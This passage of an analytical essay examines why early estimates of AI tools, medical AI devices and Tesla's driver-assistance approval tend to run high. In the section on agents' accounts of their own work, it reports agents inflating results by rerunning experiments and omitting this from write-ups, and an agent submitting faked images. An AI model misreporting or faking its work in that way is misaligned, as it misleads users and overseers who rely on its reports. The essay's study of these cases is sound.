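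METR's own staff, who knew about the first trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. They may have been better calibrated, but they may also have overcorrected or had work that suits AI less well. About 2% of the people METR emailed took part, so enthusiasts could be overrepresented. METR knows of only one study, the trial by Becker and colleagues, that compared people's beliefs with experimental results for the same people. How much developers overestimate today's tools is therefore unknown.

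### Why practice doesn't always help

Small everyday tasks provide separate evidence that people expect AI to save more time than it does. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, ran three experiments with 2,691 participants in the United States. The tasks included adding 27 and 56, naming an Olympic medallist and summarizing a short article, and all of them took less than five minutes by hand. In one experiment, 600 people predicted how long such tasks would take, and 1,001 people did them, either alone or with a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The averages were as follows:

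| | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 99.0 seconds | 93.7 seconds |
| With AI | 43.3 seconds | 86.2 seconds |
| Saving | 55.7 seconds | 7.5 seconds |

People predicted well how long they would take without AI. Nearly all of the error was in their estimates for working with AI. Tasks took twice as long with it as they expected. Writing the request alone took 48.7 seconds on average, longer than people predicted for the whole task, and dealing with the reply took another 37.6 seconds. On the easier half of the tasks, AI made people about ten seconds slower. The measured saving of 7.5 seconds was too small to distinguish from chance.

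AI reduced the effort people reported by 0.62 points on a seven-point scale, less than the 0.90 they had predicted. People who use a chatbot to avoid some thinking may therefore be getting part of what they want, even if it doesn't save them time.

The experiment required everyone in the AI group to send at least one request, which is unrealistic for tasks like adding two numbers. But when participants in another of the experiments could choose, they used AI on 38% of the easy tasks. A separate group, asked how they would prefer to do such tasks, had chosen AI only 20% of the time. These results can't be extended to work that takes hours, where typing a request is a tiny part of the total time. But like METR's trial, they show people overestimating AI's time savings, in a different population and on very different tasks, so the evidence no longer comes only from METR's 16 programmers.

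The evidence that using AI makes people's judgement worse is much weaker. In the third experiment, with 592 people, some participants did two tasks with AI and others did two alone. All of them then did two easy tasks and could choose whether to use AI. Those who had started with AI chose it 44.5% of the time, compared with 27.7% for those who had started alone. Afterwards, both groups tended to agree that the easy tasks were faster to do alone, but those who had started with AI agreed less, by about a third of a point on a seven-point scale.

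Yu and colleagues conclude that using AI made people's calibration worse. But they measured this with a rating of agreement, not an estimate in seconds, so they can't tell how much the error grew. The experiment also covered only a few minutes of use. The researchers acknowledge that people may have chosen AI again out of inertia. People may then have rated it more favourably to justify the choice. The finding that use worsens calibration rests on this one experiment until someone repeats it over weeks.

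There is better evidence that experience can fail to correct an overestimate. The developers in METR's first trial expected AI tools to reduce the time their work took by 24%, and after many hours of using the tools, they still estimated a reduction of 20%. The trial found that the work took 19% longer with the tools.

Users can easily misjudge how much time a tool saves because one person's experience is very weak evidence. Some tasks take ten minutes and others take a day, with or without AI. METR needed 246 tasks, randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI, to narrow its estimate to a slowdown of between 2% and 39%. The average participant did about 15. If tasks varied as much for one person as for the group, a developer who analysed their own 15 tasks perfectly would get a range from about a third less time with AI to more than twice as much. Outside a trial, developers also give AI the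 tasks that seem to suit it, and may then credit the tool for work that would have gone quickly anyway.

People learn faster when they can see clearly whether a tool has succeeded, and a failed task is much easier to notice than one that took 19% too long. The Answer.AI team lost its early enthusiasm for Devin within a month because it wrote down the outcome of every task.

### More code, few more releases

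Users may also overestimate AI because it speeds up the most visible part of their work. A developer who watches an agent write hundreds of lines in a minute sees a huge gain, but someone still has to review, test and release the code. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measures how much of the gain remains after these steps, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code.

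Researchers compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer in the same week one year earlier. Comparing them with non-adopters from the same period would have been less reliable, since many of those people were using AI privately. The number of commits, or saved sets of changes, rose by 40% with tools that complete code as the developer types. The total increase was 140% with the addition of agents that work alongside the developer, and 180% with agents that work on their own. But the number of projects people worked on rose by only 50%, and the number of software releases by 30%.

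Comparing 180% with 30% slightly exaggerates how much of the gain is lost before release. In the MIT Sloan School of Management article *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, Eastwood explains that the researchers calculated no effect on releases for agents that work on their own, because those agents can't release software directly. Comparing 140% with 30% is fairer. The gain also shrinks within a single type of tool. Agents that work alongside the developer raised lines of code by 741%, proposed changes by 65% and releases by 20%.

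Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which code and human effort are poor substitutes. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, where zero would mean that extra code can't replace any human effort at all. Suppose, for illustration, that code and human review matter equally at one stage of the work, and both start at 1. With that elasticity, the standard formula is:

output = (½ × code^−3 + ½ × review^−3)^(−1/3)

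If AI raises the amount of code to 2.8 times its previous level and the amount of review stays the same, output rises to 1.24 times its previous level. Even unlimited code would raise output to only 1.26 times, because almost all of the delay would then be in review. A developer who judged the tool by the amount of code would think productivity had nearly tripled, when it had risen by about a quarter.

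A 30% rise in releases is still a substantial benefit, and more developers may get it as agents take over reviewing and testing. But more releases don't necessarily mean more software that people use. In the four app marketplaces studied, the number of new apps had generally risen since mid-2025, but total use of apps in their first three months had not risen in any marketplace. The new apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them. The data also leave out software that companies build for themselves.

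Demirer and colleagues didn't ask developers what they believed, so their results show how someone could be misled but not how many people are. Demirer told Eastwood that developers report doing "in a matter of minutes what used to take an entire day". That may well be true of the coding, but a manager who expects the whole product to be finished that much faster will be disappointed.

### Agents' accounts of their own work

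Language models add a new problem because they produce written reports of how well they have done. A user too busy to check the work may rely on the report.

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked a range of models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 programming tasks, then had them attempt the tasks. Every model's average estimate was higher than its success rate. Most models could still tell easier tasks from harder ones better than chance, so a user could treat a low estimate as a reason to check that task first.

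Feedback helped some models more than others. In a second experiment, the researchers offered each model nine programming jobs in a row, paying $1 for a success and charging $1 for a failure. They chose the jobs so that the model could do about half of them. Accepting every job would earn nothing on average, while perfect judgement would earn 50 cents per job. Some models, including several versions of Claude Sonnet, learned to turn down more jobs and made a profit. GPT-4.1 kept accepting too many and roughly broke even. Even with the results from the first eight jobs, every model still put its chance of succeeding at the ninth above 50%.

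In the last experiment, ten models worked through problems from SWE-bench Verified and estimated their chance of success after every step. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their confidence rose quickly on problems they would eventually solve, but it also rose, more slowly, on problems they would fail. Someone who asked late in a long run would therefore get an optimistic estimate whether or not the model was going to succeed.

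Barkan and colleagues note that other researchers had already found overconfidence in language models in several settings, but the result may be out of date. The newest models they tested were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and they had to switch off the models' step-by-step reasoning for two of the three experiments. *The Shelf Life of LLM findings* (Turner, 2026) describes a Stanford project that retested 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models. Within 15 months of publication, most of the findings no longer held or had become much weaker. Rabanser and colleagues also found that newer agents were better calibrated in their tests.

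Newer models can still overstate what they have achieved. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had to invent a better way to train a language model. Each had 3,000 hours on specialized chips and no internet access. Epoch AI compared their methods with one recently published by human researchers, which neither model had seen. After adjustment for its slower training, Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, and Fable's achieved no real improvement.

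The agents' write-ups gave a different impression. Both agents had rerun nearly identical experiments until luck produced a better score, an example of the optimizer's curse within a single project. Their transcripts show that both had worked out that this would inflate the results. Fable's notes describe the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Fable's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them at all. Both write-ups also described their methods in detail without making clear that the methods did little or already existed. Owen and Bye point out that these accounts weren't directly untrue, which makes the problem harder to detect. But this was a single, unusually hard task, so it can't show how often agents exaggerate in ordinary work.

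Good prose may make such reports more convincing. A colleague's clear, detailed report usually took some thought, so readers can reasonably treat it as a sign of careful work. But a language model can write just as clearly about a method that does nothing, so readers who judge its reports by the same standard will trust them too much. This explanation is plausible, but Owen and Bye examined what the agents wrote, not what readers believed, and Barkan and colleagues measured the models' confidence without showing it to users. The evidence that agents overstate their results is therefore stronger than the evidence that users believe the overstatements.

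Readers would often be wrong to trust a finished manuscript. EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (2026) reports on a December study of 135 papers written by AI agents. The researchers found integrity defects in 84% of the papers, and only three of the nine agents produced a paper that passed the integrity review.

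## What certifiers see before they approve a system

People who can't check an AI system themselves often rely on a certifier, such as a regulator or a hospital committee. Critics usually accuse regulators of too much caution, because officials get more blame for approving a bad product than for delaying a good one. It is therefore puzzling that they would overrate the systems they approve.

New systems are overrated partly because caution raises the pass mark without making the test more accurate. Suppose the true success rates of many systems average 60%, with a standard deviation of 3 points, and a certifier's test has a standard error of 3 points. If the certifier approves every system that scores above 64%, the approved systems will score 66.3% on average, but their true average will be 63.1%. If a more cautious certifier requires 68%, the two averages will be 69.6% and 64.8%. The cautious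 certifier approves better systems, but if it takes the scores at face value, it overestimates them by 4.8 points on average instead of 3.1. This is a form of the optimizer's curse, which is usually described for choosing the top scorer but also applies to approving every system above a pass mark.

The way approval works can add to the error:

- The applicant supplies much of the evidence.
- Approval may rest on a product's similarity to an older one.
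- Tests cover scenarios that someone specified in advance.
- The software can change after approval.
- Some products need no approval before they go on sale.

### Medical devices that resemble older ones

Nearly all AI medical devices in the United States reach the market through 510(k) clearance, which requires the manufacturer to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one the agency has already cleared. The FDA doesn't normally require clinical data for this (Healthcare Brew, 2025). By July 2025 the agency had authorized more than 1,200 AI devices (TechTarget).

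Approving a device because it is equivalent to an earlier one makes sense for a new version of a familiar instrument, because repeating old trials would cost a lot and reveal little. Similarity is a weaker guide for software that learns from data. Two programs that detect bleeding in brain scans may have similar test scores, but if they were trained on scans from different patients, they can fail on different patients too. Small losses can also accumulate. If each new product could score 2 points below its predecessor and still count as equivalent, the fifth successor could be 10 points worse than the original. And if nobody measured how the original performed in ordinary hospitals, showing that a new device is equivalent to it doesn't establish how well the new device will work there.

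In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall database in November 2024 to look for signs of problems after clearance. They used the agency's summaries to record whether each manufacturer had reported a prospective trial, a test on existing patient data, or no clinical validation.

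Manufacturers had recalled 60 of the devices (6.3%) a total of 182 times. Diagnostic or measurement errors caused 109 of these recalls. After adjustment for company type, clearance year and medical specialty, the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported validation (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7) and 5.9 times as high for devices from publicly traded companies.

About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate in an earlier study of all 510(k) devices. Faults in AI devices may appear soon after ordinary hospitals start using them, but the comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because a device cleared in 2023 had no time to have a late recall before the study ended. A few devices with many recalls also have a large influence on the 43% figure. About 3.4% of devices had a first recall within one year of clearance, and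 8.2% within five.

The link between recalls and missing validation is also uncertain. Some manufacturers may have tested their devices without reporting it. More people have a chance to find faults in a widely sold device, and Lee and colleagues did not adjust for how much hospitals used each one. Differences in use could explain some of the gap between public and private companies, which they suggest may reflect investors' pressure for fast launches. Their count may also miss many faults because it leaves out software updates that companies didn't label as recalls.

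A newer analysis found a weaker link between missing clinical evidence and recalls. Ren, Fraser and Caiani (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices that the FDA had authorized by August 2024. Manufacturers recalled 43 of them, after a median of 458 days. Devices with missing information about clinical studies had a 39% higher recall rate than devices with published studies, but the 95% interval ran from 16% lower to 252% higher. Ren and colleagues still conclude that missing evidence is associated with recalls. Their result is compatible with both the earlier one and no link, and the two studies cover many of the same devices.

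Both studies show that the FDA often clears AI devices without the kind of evidence that would reveal an overestimate, but neither measures how often the FDA overestimates a device. A recall may have nothing to do with diagnostic accuracy, as when a part overheats. A device can also fall well short of its advertised accuracy for years without being recalled, because each hospital sees only its own cases.

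### Checking cars before or after they go on sale

In the European Union, an authority has to issue a "type approval" before a vehicle or component goes on sale, as the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, explained in April 2026. In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA checks them once they are on the road. American regulators therefore don't estimate how well a driver-assistance system works before its launch, so they can't overrate it at that stage. Buyers may not know this and may assume that somebody has approved the cars they see in a showroom.

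The later checks also depend on the manufacturer's evidence. In 2025 NHTSA opened an audit of Tesla's crash reports because the company had submitted many of them several months or more after the crashes (*Information Request ID AQ25002-01*, 2025). The product can also change during an investigation. Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, asked Tesla about statements made in August 2025 that an upcoming update would "reduce the need for driver attention".

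Checking afterwards lets the agency study what happened to real drivers, and the agency doesn't always rule against the company. In March 2026, the same week NHTSA upgraded its investigation of crashes in poor visibility, it rejected a petition to recall about 2.26 million Teslas for unintended acceleration after finding that the cars responded as their drivers intended (CBT News' *NHTSA escalates Tesla FSD investigation after additional crashes*).

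### How the Netherlands approved Tesla's system

On 10 April 2026, RDW approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, for use in the Netherlands, the first such approval in Europe. FSD is a Level 2 system, and drivers can take their hands off the wheel as long as they watch the road. Because it doesn't fully meet the United Nations regulation for driver assistance, Tesla needed an exemption under Article 39 of the EU's vehicle approval law, which requires showing an equivalent level of safety, according to Jakobi's *Tesla Assisted Driving*. One country grants the exemption provisionally, others may recognize it, and a vote of all member states decides whether it applies across the EU.

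RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes more than 18 months of work. The authority did over 1,000 test runs and spent more than 3,000 hours testing on tracks and public roads, including in heavy traffic and extreme weather. It also used data from 1.8 million kilometres of driving with FSD in Europe, and compared test cars with FSD to recent Teslas without it. RDW says it checked how Tesla collected the data and that its own experts reviewed the statistics.

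Tesla must have supplied the records for most of the 1.8 million kilometres, because RDW would have had to average 600 km/h to cover that distance in 3,000 hours of driving. RDW could check whether the records were accurate, but it could not change which roads, drivers and weather they covered.

The distance is also too short to measure serious crashes. Tesla's own 2025 data for North America gives a rate of 0.51 major collisions (the kind that set off an airbag) per million miles for newer Teslas with a person driving and 0.20 with FSD. The table shows how many major collisions to expect at those rates.

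| Distance with FSD in Europe | Expected at the manual rate | Expected at the FSD rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 million km, before approval | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 24 million km, in the first two months or so after approval | 7.6 | 3.0 |

If Tesla's FSD were no safer than manual driving, it would still have a 57% chance of driving 1.8 million kilometres without a major collision. The road data therefore could not show whether the system reduces serious crashes, though test runs by RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, could reveal many faults.

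The distance driven after approval is more informative. By June 2026, nearly 40,000 cars had driven 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents", according to RDW. If that means no airbag crashes, the record is better than Tesla's American data would predict, since a fleet with FSD's crash rate in that data would have only a 5% chance of matching it. European roads may be safer, or the European software may be better. But RDW did not define a relevant incident, and it may count only crashes that it attributes to the system. Either way, the distance is far too short to reveal much about deaths.

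### What Tesla told European regulators

Reuters' *Tesla presented misleading ‘Full Self-Driving’ safety data to European regulators* (June 2026) is based on letters and emails the agency obtained through public records requests. In November 2024, Tesla sent the Dutch regulator RDW a link to its safety report and wrote that more use of FSD "leads to safer roads". Soon after RDW approved FSD, a Tesla policy manager sent Swedish regulators slides with the company's sevenfold safety ratio and its estimate of 32,000 lives saved, both based on mismatched crash data.

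RDW replied that it "does not rely on marketing claims or external statistics", but did not say whether it had assessed the American figures. The Dutch infrastructure minister, Vincent Karremans, told parliament that the figures had played no part in the approval (Gore-Langton's *Minister won’t review Tesla self-driving cars despite concerns* (2026)). RDW also denied that Tesla had given it misleading data (NL Times' *Dutch regulator rejects claims Tesla misled regulators on self-driving safety data* (2026)). That denial is consistent with the letters if RDW meant the test data it assessed and not the linked safety report.

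The correspondence therefore doesn't show that Tesla's American statistics influenced the Dutch decision. They may have mattered more in Greece, where a regulator explaining why the country aimed to approve FSD cited data "from the other side of the Atlantic" showing a very significant drop in accidents. The Greek ministry would not tell Reuters whether the data came from Tesla. Swedish officials said they look beyond headline figures, and a Norwegian official told Tesla owners that the company had produced its numbers itself and that they were hard to relate to official accident statistics.

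Tesla also gave regulators evidence from Europe. Claims Journal's *Tesla Is Browbeating The EU to OK Its Full Self-Driving Tech* (2026), a later Reuters investigation, reports that Tesla compared FSD cars driven by its own professional drivers with cars driven by ordinary owners. The FSD sample was too small to estimate crash rates, so Tesla counted events such as hard braking and honking. All seven researchers Reuters consulted said the comparison provided no evidence that FSD prevents fatal crashes. The choice of drivers could matter a great deal. For example, if trained drivers miss one in 1,000 of the system's dangerous mistakes and owners miss one in 100, owners will crash ten times as often with the same software.

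The same investigation found that Tesla repeatedly asked RDW to make its review less intensive and had some success in setting the methods. Tesla disputed a €365,000 invoice for five months of work, and RDW offered to reduce the depth of the review, according to The News International's *Tesla FSD Europe approval faces safety doubts* (2026). RDW said that contact with manufacturers is routine in assessments and doesn't compromise its independence. Some negotiation is unavoidable, since the manufacturer knows the system best. But an applicant who helps choose the tests can steer them toward situations the system handles well, even without hiding anything.

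Outsiders can't tell how much this mattered, because RDW has not published its findings. In April 2025 Tesla asked RDW to confirm that it would never release a certain document. RDW says it withheld its evaluation on its own initiative, to protect trade secrets. Regulators in six other countries have also refused to release information about FSD testing (Carscoops' *Tesla Asked The Dutch To Promise Its FSD Data Would Never Go* (2026)).

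Secrecy is a bigger problem because other governments rely heavily on the Dutch research. Suppose a thorough review has a 20% chance of missing a serious fault. If three countries each do their own review, and their errors are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.8%. If two of them instead accept the first country's review, the chance is still 20%, even though three governments have approved the system.

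### Where European approval stands

RDW has softened its claim about FSD's safety. In April it wrote that strict driver monitoring made FSD "safer than other driver assistance systems", and in June it wrote that FSD was "at least as safe as" those systems. Both claims compare FSD with other driver assistance systems, not with an attentive person driving unaided.

Both versions rely on driver monitoring. Popa (2026) reports in *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* that a US congressman asked NHTSA in September whether Tesla's monitoring works. The European software may behave differently. RDW warns that the two versions aren't comparable, which is also a reason not to cite American crash statistics in the system's favour.

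Under pressure from France, Germany and other countries, Tesla has since made the European version stricter. Drivers get earlier warnings when they look away and must hold the wheel above 130 km/h. The system could originally exceed the speed limit by up to 50%, but now by at most 10% (Afonso, 2026, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*). Tesla also renamed the system in Europe from Full Self-Driving to Tesla Assisted Driving. RDW, which had approved the earlier settings, may have overestimated their safety or accepted a risk that other governments did not.

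About a dozen EU countries have recognized the Dutch approval, and a vote on EU-wide approval is scheduled for 15 December 2026. Approval requires the support of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the population. France, once among the most vocal critics, announced on 4 December that it would vote in favour (Claims Journal, *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level*, 2026). Germany's transport minister had backed fast approval in October (Stan, *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla’s driver-assistance software*, 2026). However, according to Jakobi, the European Commission wrote in a letter that everyone involved considers further technical changes necessary first. If the member states reject the proposal, the national approvals will expire after six months.

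### Buyers who have to certify for themselves

Most tools built on large language models face no comparable review. A company can usually sell a general chatbot or coding agent based on its own evaluations, and independent tests often come after launch, as they did for ChatGPT Health. The buyer, such as a hospital committee or a firm's technology department, then does the last check before use.

The American Hospital Association responded to the recall study by advising health care leaders to watch for gaps in clinical validation (*Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices*). Tinglong Dai, who co-wrote the study, told Healthcare Brew that users need to understand the difference between reported and real-world performance. This is good advice, but many buyers don't have the data to follow it.

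Suppose a company tries an AI assistant on 30 tasks and it succeeds on 27. That is a 90% success rate, but the result is compatible with a true rate from about 73% to 98%. The company would need to test each tool on about 680 tasks, and have someone judge every result, to have an 80% chance of telling a tool that succeeds 90% of the time from one that succeeds 85% of the time. Pilots can also overstate a product's performance if keen volunteers take part and the vendor's engineers are available to help. The result goes out of date if the vendor later replaces the underlying language model.

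Hospitals are in a better position with prediction models because they have records of what happened to past patients. Estimating a sepsis alarm's sensitivity to within about 10 percentage points takes roughly 100 sepsis cases. If 7% of hospitalizations involve sepsis, 100 cases would come from about 1,400 hospitalizations, which a large hospital may have in a month or two. The hospital can run the model on those records without showing staff the alarms, provided that it counts only predictions made before doctors acted. Epic's first sepsis model did much worse in outside tests than Epic had reported. Many of the hundreds of hospitals that adopted it probably had enough data to discover this themselves, though they would also have needed access to the model and staff with the time and skills to test it.

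A committee may mistake other buyers' choices for independent evidence. If 200 hospitals use a product, the committee may count 200 favourable judgements, even if every hospital relied on the vendor's figures and the only judgement behind those choices was the vendor's own.

### When approving early makes sense

Certifiers can have good reasons to approve a system while the evidence is still limited. If the system works, people go without its benefits while certifiers wait. Some evidence also comes only from use. In the Netherlands, about two months of public driving with FSD covered 13 times as many kilometres as the road data RDW used in its assessment.

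Suppose a new system would prevent ten deaths a month if it works and cause two a month if it doesn't, and a year of study would settle the question. If the chance that it works is 50%, approving it now would prevent an expected 60 deaths during that year (0.5 × 10 × 12) and cause an expected 12 (0.5 × 2 × 12), so the certifier should approve it now. If the chance is only 10%, approving it now would prevent an expected 12 deaths and cause about 22. The break-even point is a chance of one in six.

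A certifier who relies on inflated evidence can therefore make the wrong choice even if their reasoning is sound. Elon Musk wrote that the delay in approving FSD in France "will result in deaths", according to The News International. That follows only if FSD prevents deaths, which regulators were trying to check. The harm from waiting also depends on the alternative. A patient with no other treatment may lose a great deal, while a driver without FSD can still drive the same car with its automatic emergency braking, and loses only whatever safety FSD would add.

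The argument for early approval also assumes that someone measures the results and withdraws harmful systems. Otherwise the two deaths a month continue indefinitely. RDW has partly met this condition by requiring monthly reports from Tesla instead of the usual annual ones, although outsiders can't examine them. NHTSA collects crash reports but not the mileage needed to calculate crash rates. For medical devices, Lee and colleagues found that 108 of the 182 recalls were still unresolved when their study ended, and 20 of those had been open for more than three years. With most language-model tools, nobody outside the developer and its customers collects the results.

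Withdrawing a product also becomes harder as more people use it. When a Dutch member of parliament called for a pause in June, nearly 40,000 cars already had FSD. Karremans refused, partly because a pause would cast doubt on a system that RDW had tested. Starting with a few thousand cars would have produced evidence more slowly, but it would have limited the harm from a bad system and made it easier to refuse approval later. A small trial is also fairer to pedestrians and other drivers, who share the risk without choosing the system.

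## Whether early estimates are too high on balance

Most of the cases described so far are overestimates, but that doesn't show that early estimates are too high on average. The argument that they are has three premises:

- The evidence available at launch favours the system, because sellers and others select what to show.
- Systems face harder conditions in use than in tests.
- The people who judge a system don't discount the evidence enough to make up for this.

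Suppose a vendor claims a success rate of *c* = 90%. A fresh test of the same kind, with no selection, gives *t* = 84%, and in use the system succeeds *p* = 70% of the time. A buyer who is a little wary of vendors believes the rate is *b* = 80%. The buyer's overestimate is

*b* − *p* = (*c* − *t*) + (*t* − *p*) − (*c* − *b*) = 6 + 14 − 10 = 10 points

Selection accounts for 6 points of the gap between launch claims and performance in real work, and harder conditions account for 14. The buyer takes only 10 points off the claim, so the estimate is still 10 points too high. A buyer who takes off 20 will be right on average, and one who takes off 30 will underestimate the system. Someone can therefore accept that launch evidence is too favorable and that real work is harder, but still reject the conclusion that early estimates are too high on balance.

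### Failures are easier to remember

Workado's detector and the first Epic sepsis model became well known because they disappointed people. Suppose 1,000 products launch with claims that are right on average, and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 points. If journalists write only about the 20 worst shortfalls, every claim they cover will be too high, by about 24 points on average.

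But the cases nobody hears about may include failures too. A hospital that switches off a poorly performing alarm rarely announces it, and the seller has no reason to.

Collections of results that researchers assembled without looking for failures are better evidence. Of the 86 image-reading algorithms that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 81% did worse on outside data. All five Epic tools did worse in independent tests than Epic had reported, though one fell short by only 0.01. These results support the premise about harder conditions, at least in medicine. The effect is uneven, however, and Epic's revised sepsis model roughly matched the company's figures.

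Epoch AI has tested the premise for language models on its own work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards it applies to people. The best models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) repeated the exercise with six newer models. None met the standard for an employee, including the two that lead Epoch AI's index of benchmark results. One research organization is a small sample, but nobody chose its tasks to make the models perform badly.

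Tests can also be harder than the work people use a system for. Benchmark writers often look for problems that current models fail, while users can limit a tool to the jobs it does well. Faulty benchmark tasks can also lower scores, as OpenAI found.

### When a developer has reason to claim less

Sellers usually gain from claiming high capability, but not always. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company meets this threshold if capabilities are advancing, or it expects them to advance, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The speed-up must also plausibly come from AI. A high estimate of how much Anthropic's models help its own researchers would therefore bring the company closer to a threshold it has promised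 to take seriously.

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company was less sure in the private version. There it gave a central estimate of just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but said that a factor above two was plausible. METR, which read both versions, calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

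In November, METR judged that the report had understated the acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed their early-warning threshold. In the same week, Cotra reports, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for accelerated progress. In an amended filing on 10 November, the company said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

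The size of the understatement is uncertain. METR estimated that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index rose 1.9 times as fast as before, but other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4. An unusually slow period before late 2025 could also make the later pace look more impressive than it is. Outsiders can't check much of this because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

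If the true figure was 1.97, "not yet by a factor of 2" was literally correct but misleading, because a reader would probably have pictured a figure well below two. Nobody has shown that the threshold influenced the wording. But the case limits the premise about selection, which is convincing for claims that help sell a product and much less convincing for claims that would bring a developer new obligations.

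### From 2.5% to 41.3%

First tests can miss much of what a model can do, because nobody yet knows how to prompt it or which tools it needs. The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) and Scale AI released in October 2025, gives an idea of how much they can miss. It consists of 240 real freelance projects from Upwork, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours. Human reviewers compare each AI agent's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

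The best agent completed 2.5% of the projects in October 2025. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 held the record at 16.1%, and in November Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

Better models explain only part of that rise. In *AI打工大排行* (2026), the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 describes a "worker-critic loop" that CAIS used in July. One agent does the project, and a second opens the files, checks them against the instructions and sends the work back until the critic accepts it or the budget runs out. Fable 5 could spend up to $150 per project, while the other models had $50. CAIS thinks the loop turned extra spending into better work. The agents of October 2025 might therefore have done better with the same help, though only rerunning them would show by how much.

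Early outside tests produce scores that are too low when elicitation is poor, but a developer that elicits its system well can claim a higher score than its customers will get. Someone who sends a single request and spends $5 shouldn't expect to match the score of an agent with a critic and a $150 budget. Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, cite a survey in which 86% of employees admitted they weren't using AI tools to their full potential. Such users may eventually match the developer's score, but they will fall short of it at launch.

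CAIS also tried replacing its human reviewers with AI ones, which would have made results much cheaper and faster. The AI reviewers ranked the models in roughly the right order, but they overrated Claude Opus 4.8 by a factor of about 2.5 and GPT-5.5 by a factor of nearly 3. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted faked images of a 3D model, and a reviewer could detect the fakes only by opening the 3D model itself.

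The sixteenfold rise in 13 months is the best argument that worrying about overestimates is out of date. But although 2.5% is too low for the agents of November 2026, it was not too low for the agent that scored it, apart from whatever better elicitation would have added. A manager who believed in October 2025 that agents could complete 40% of such projects was wrong by more than 37 points and would have had to redo almost everything. A year later, the same belief is about right for the best model. METR's later trial of programmers' productivity shows a similar change.

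Overestimates therefore don't last as long when progress is fast, but only for people who switch to the new system. Hospitals that kept the first version of Epic's sepsis model gained nothing from the second.

### Distrust after errors

People could also discount a new system too much. In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues found that people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes often preferred a human forecaster, even when the algorithm was more accurate. They called this algorithm aversion. If everyone reacted this way, a few early errors would turn overestimates into underestimates.

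Qi and Wang review later studies, which found aversion in some settings and the opposite in others. Retail managers departed from a pricing system's recommendations because they didn't trust it, and doctors' willingness to use an AI assistant depended on how capable and transparent it was. But wrong AI outputs also led radiologists to make wrong diagnoses in cases they would otherwise have got right. Huang and colleagues cite evidence that workers rely more on AI advice when tasks are harder and less predictable, even where the AI is less accurate.

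One possible explanation is that distrust grows where people see the errors. A forecaster soon learns what happened, whereas a radiologist may not learn for months that a scan was misread. Seeing errors doesn't always create distrust, though. The programmers in METR's first trial rejected most of the AI's suggestions and still believed it was saving them time.

Distrust can also sustain itself, because a person who stops using a tool no longer sees its successes and may not notice when a new version fixes the fault. Qi and Wang mention a mathematical analysis by De Véricourt and Gurkan in which people who supervise a machine may never learn whether it is better than they are, partly because they explore too little.

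Many employees are sceptical of AI. In a 2025 survey, 62% called it significantly overhyped. In a 2026 survey, 54% had bypassed AI tools and done tasks by hand in the previous month, and another 33% hadn't used AI at all. These figures show that many people discount what they hear about AI, but not that they discount it too much, because someone who does a task by hand may know that the tool is bad at it.

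### Forecasts that were too low

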